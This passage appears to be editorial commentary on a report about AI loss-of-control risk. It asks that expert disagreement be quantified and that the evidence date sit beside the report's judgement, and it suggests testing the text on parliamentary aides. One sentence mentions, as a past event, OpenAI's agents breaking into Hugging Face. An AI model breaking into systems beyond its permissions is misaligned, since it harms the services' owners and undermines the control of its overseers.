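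Saying that "some" experts find loss of control implausible while others think even extinction is possible leaves readers to guess how many hold each view. Surveys of researchers are imperfect, but they would give a rough idea. The report's judgement that AI systems could not yet cause a severe loss of control rests on evidence published before December 2025, before AISI tested Mythos Preview and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Someone who quotes it a year later without the date makes it sound like a claim about current systems. Putting the date in the same sentence as the judgement could reduce this risk.

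It is unclear whether the writers have tested the text on its intended readers. They could give the passage on loss of control to twenty parliamentary aides and ask each to summarize it for a minister in two sentences. If several aides left out the date or the disagreement, the writers would know which sentences to change.
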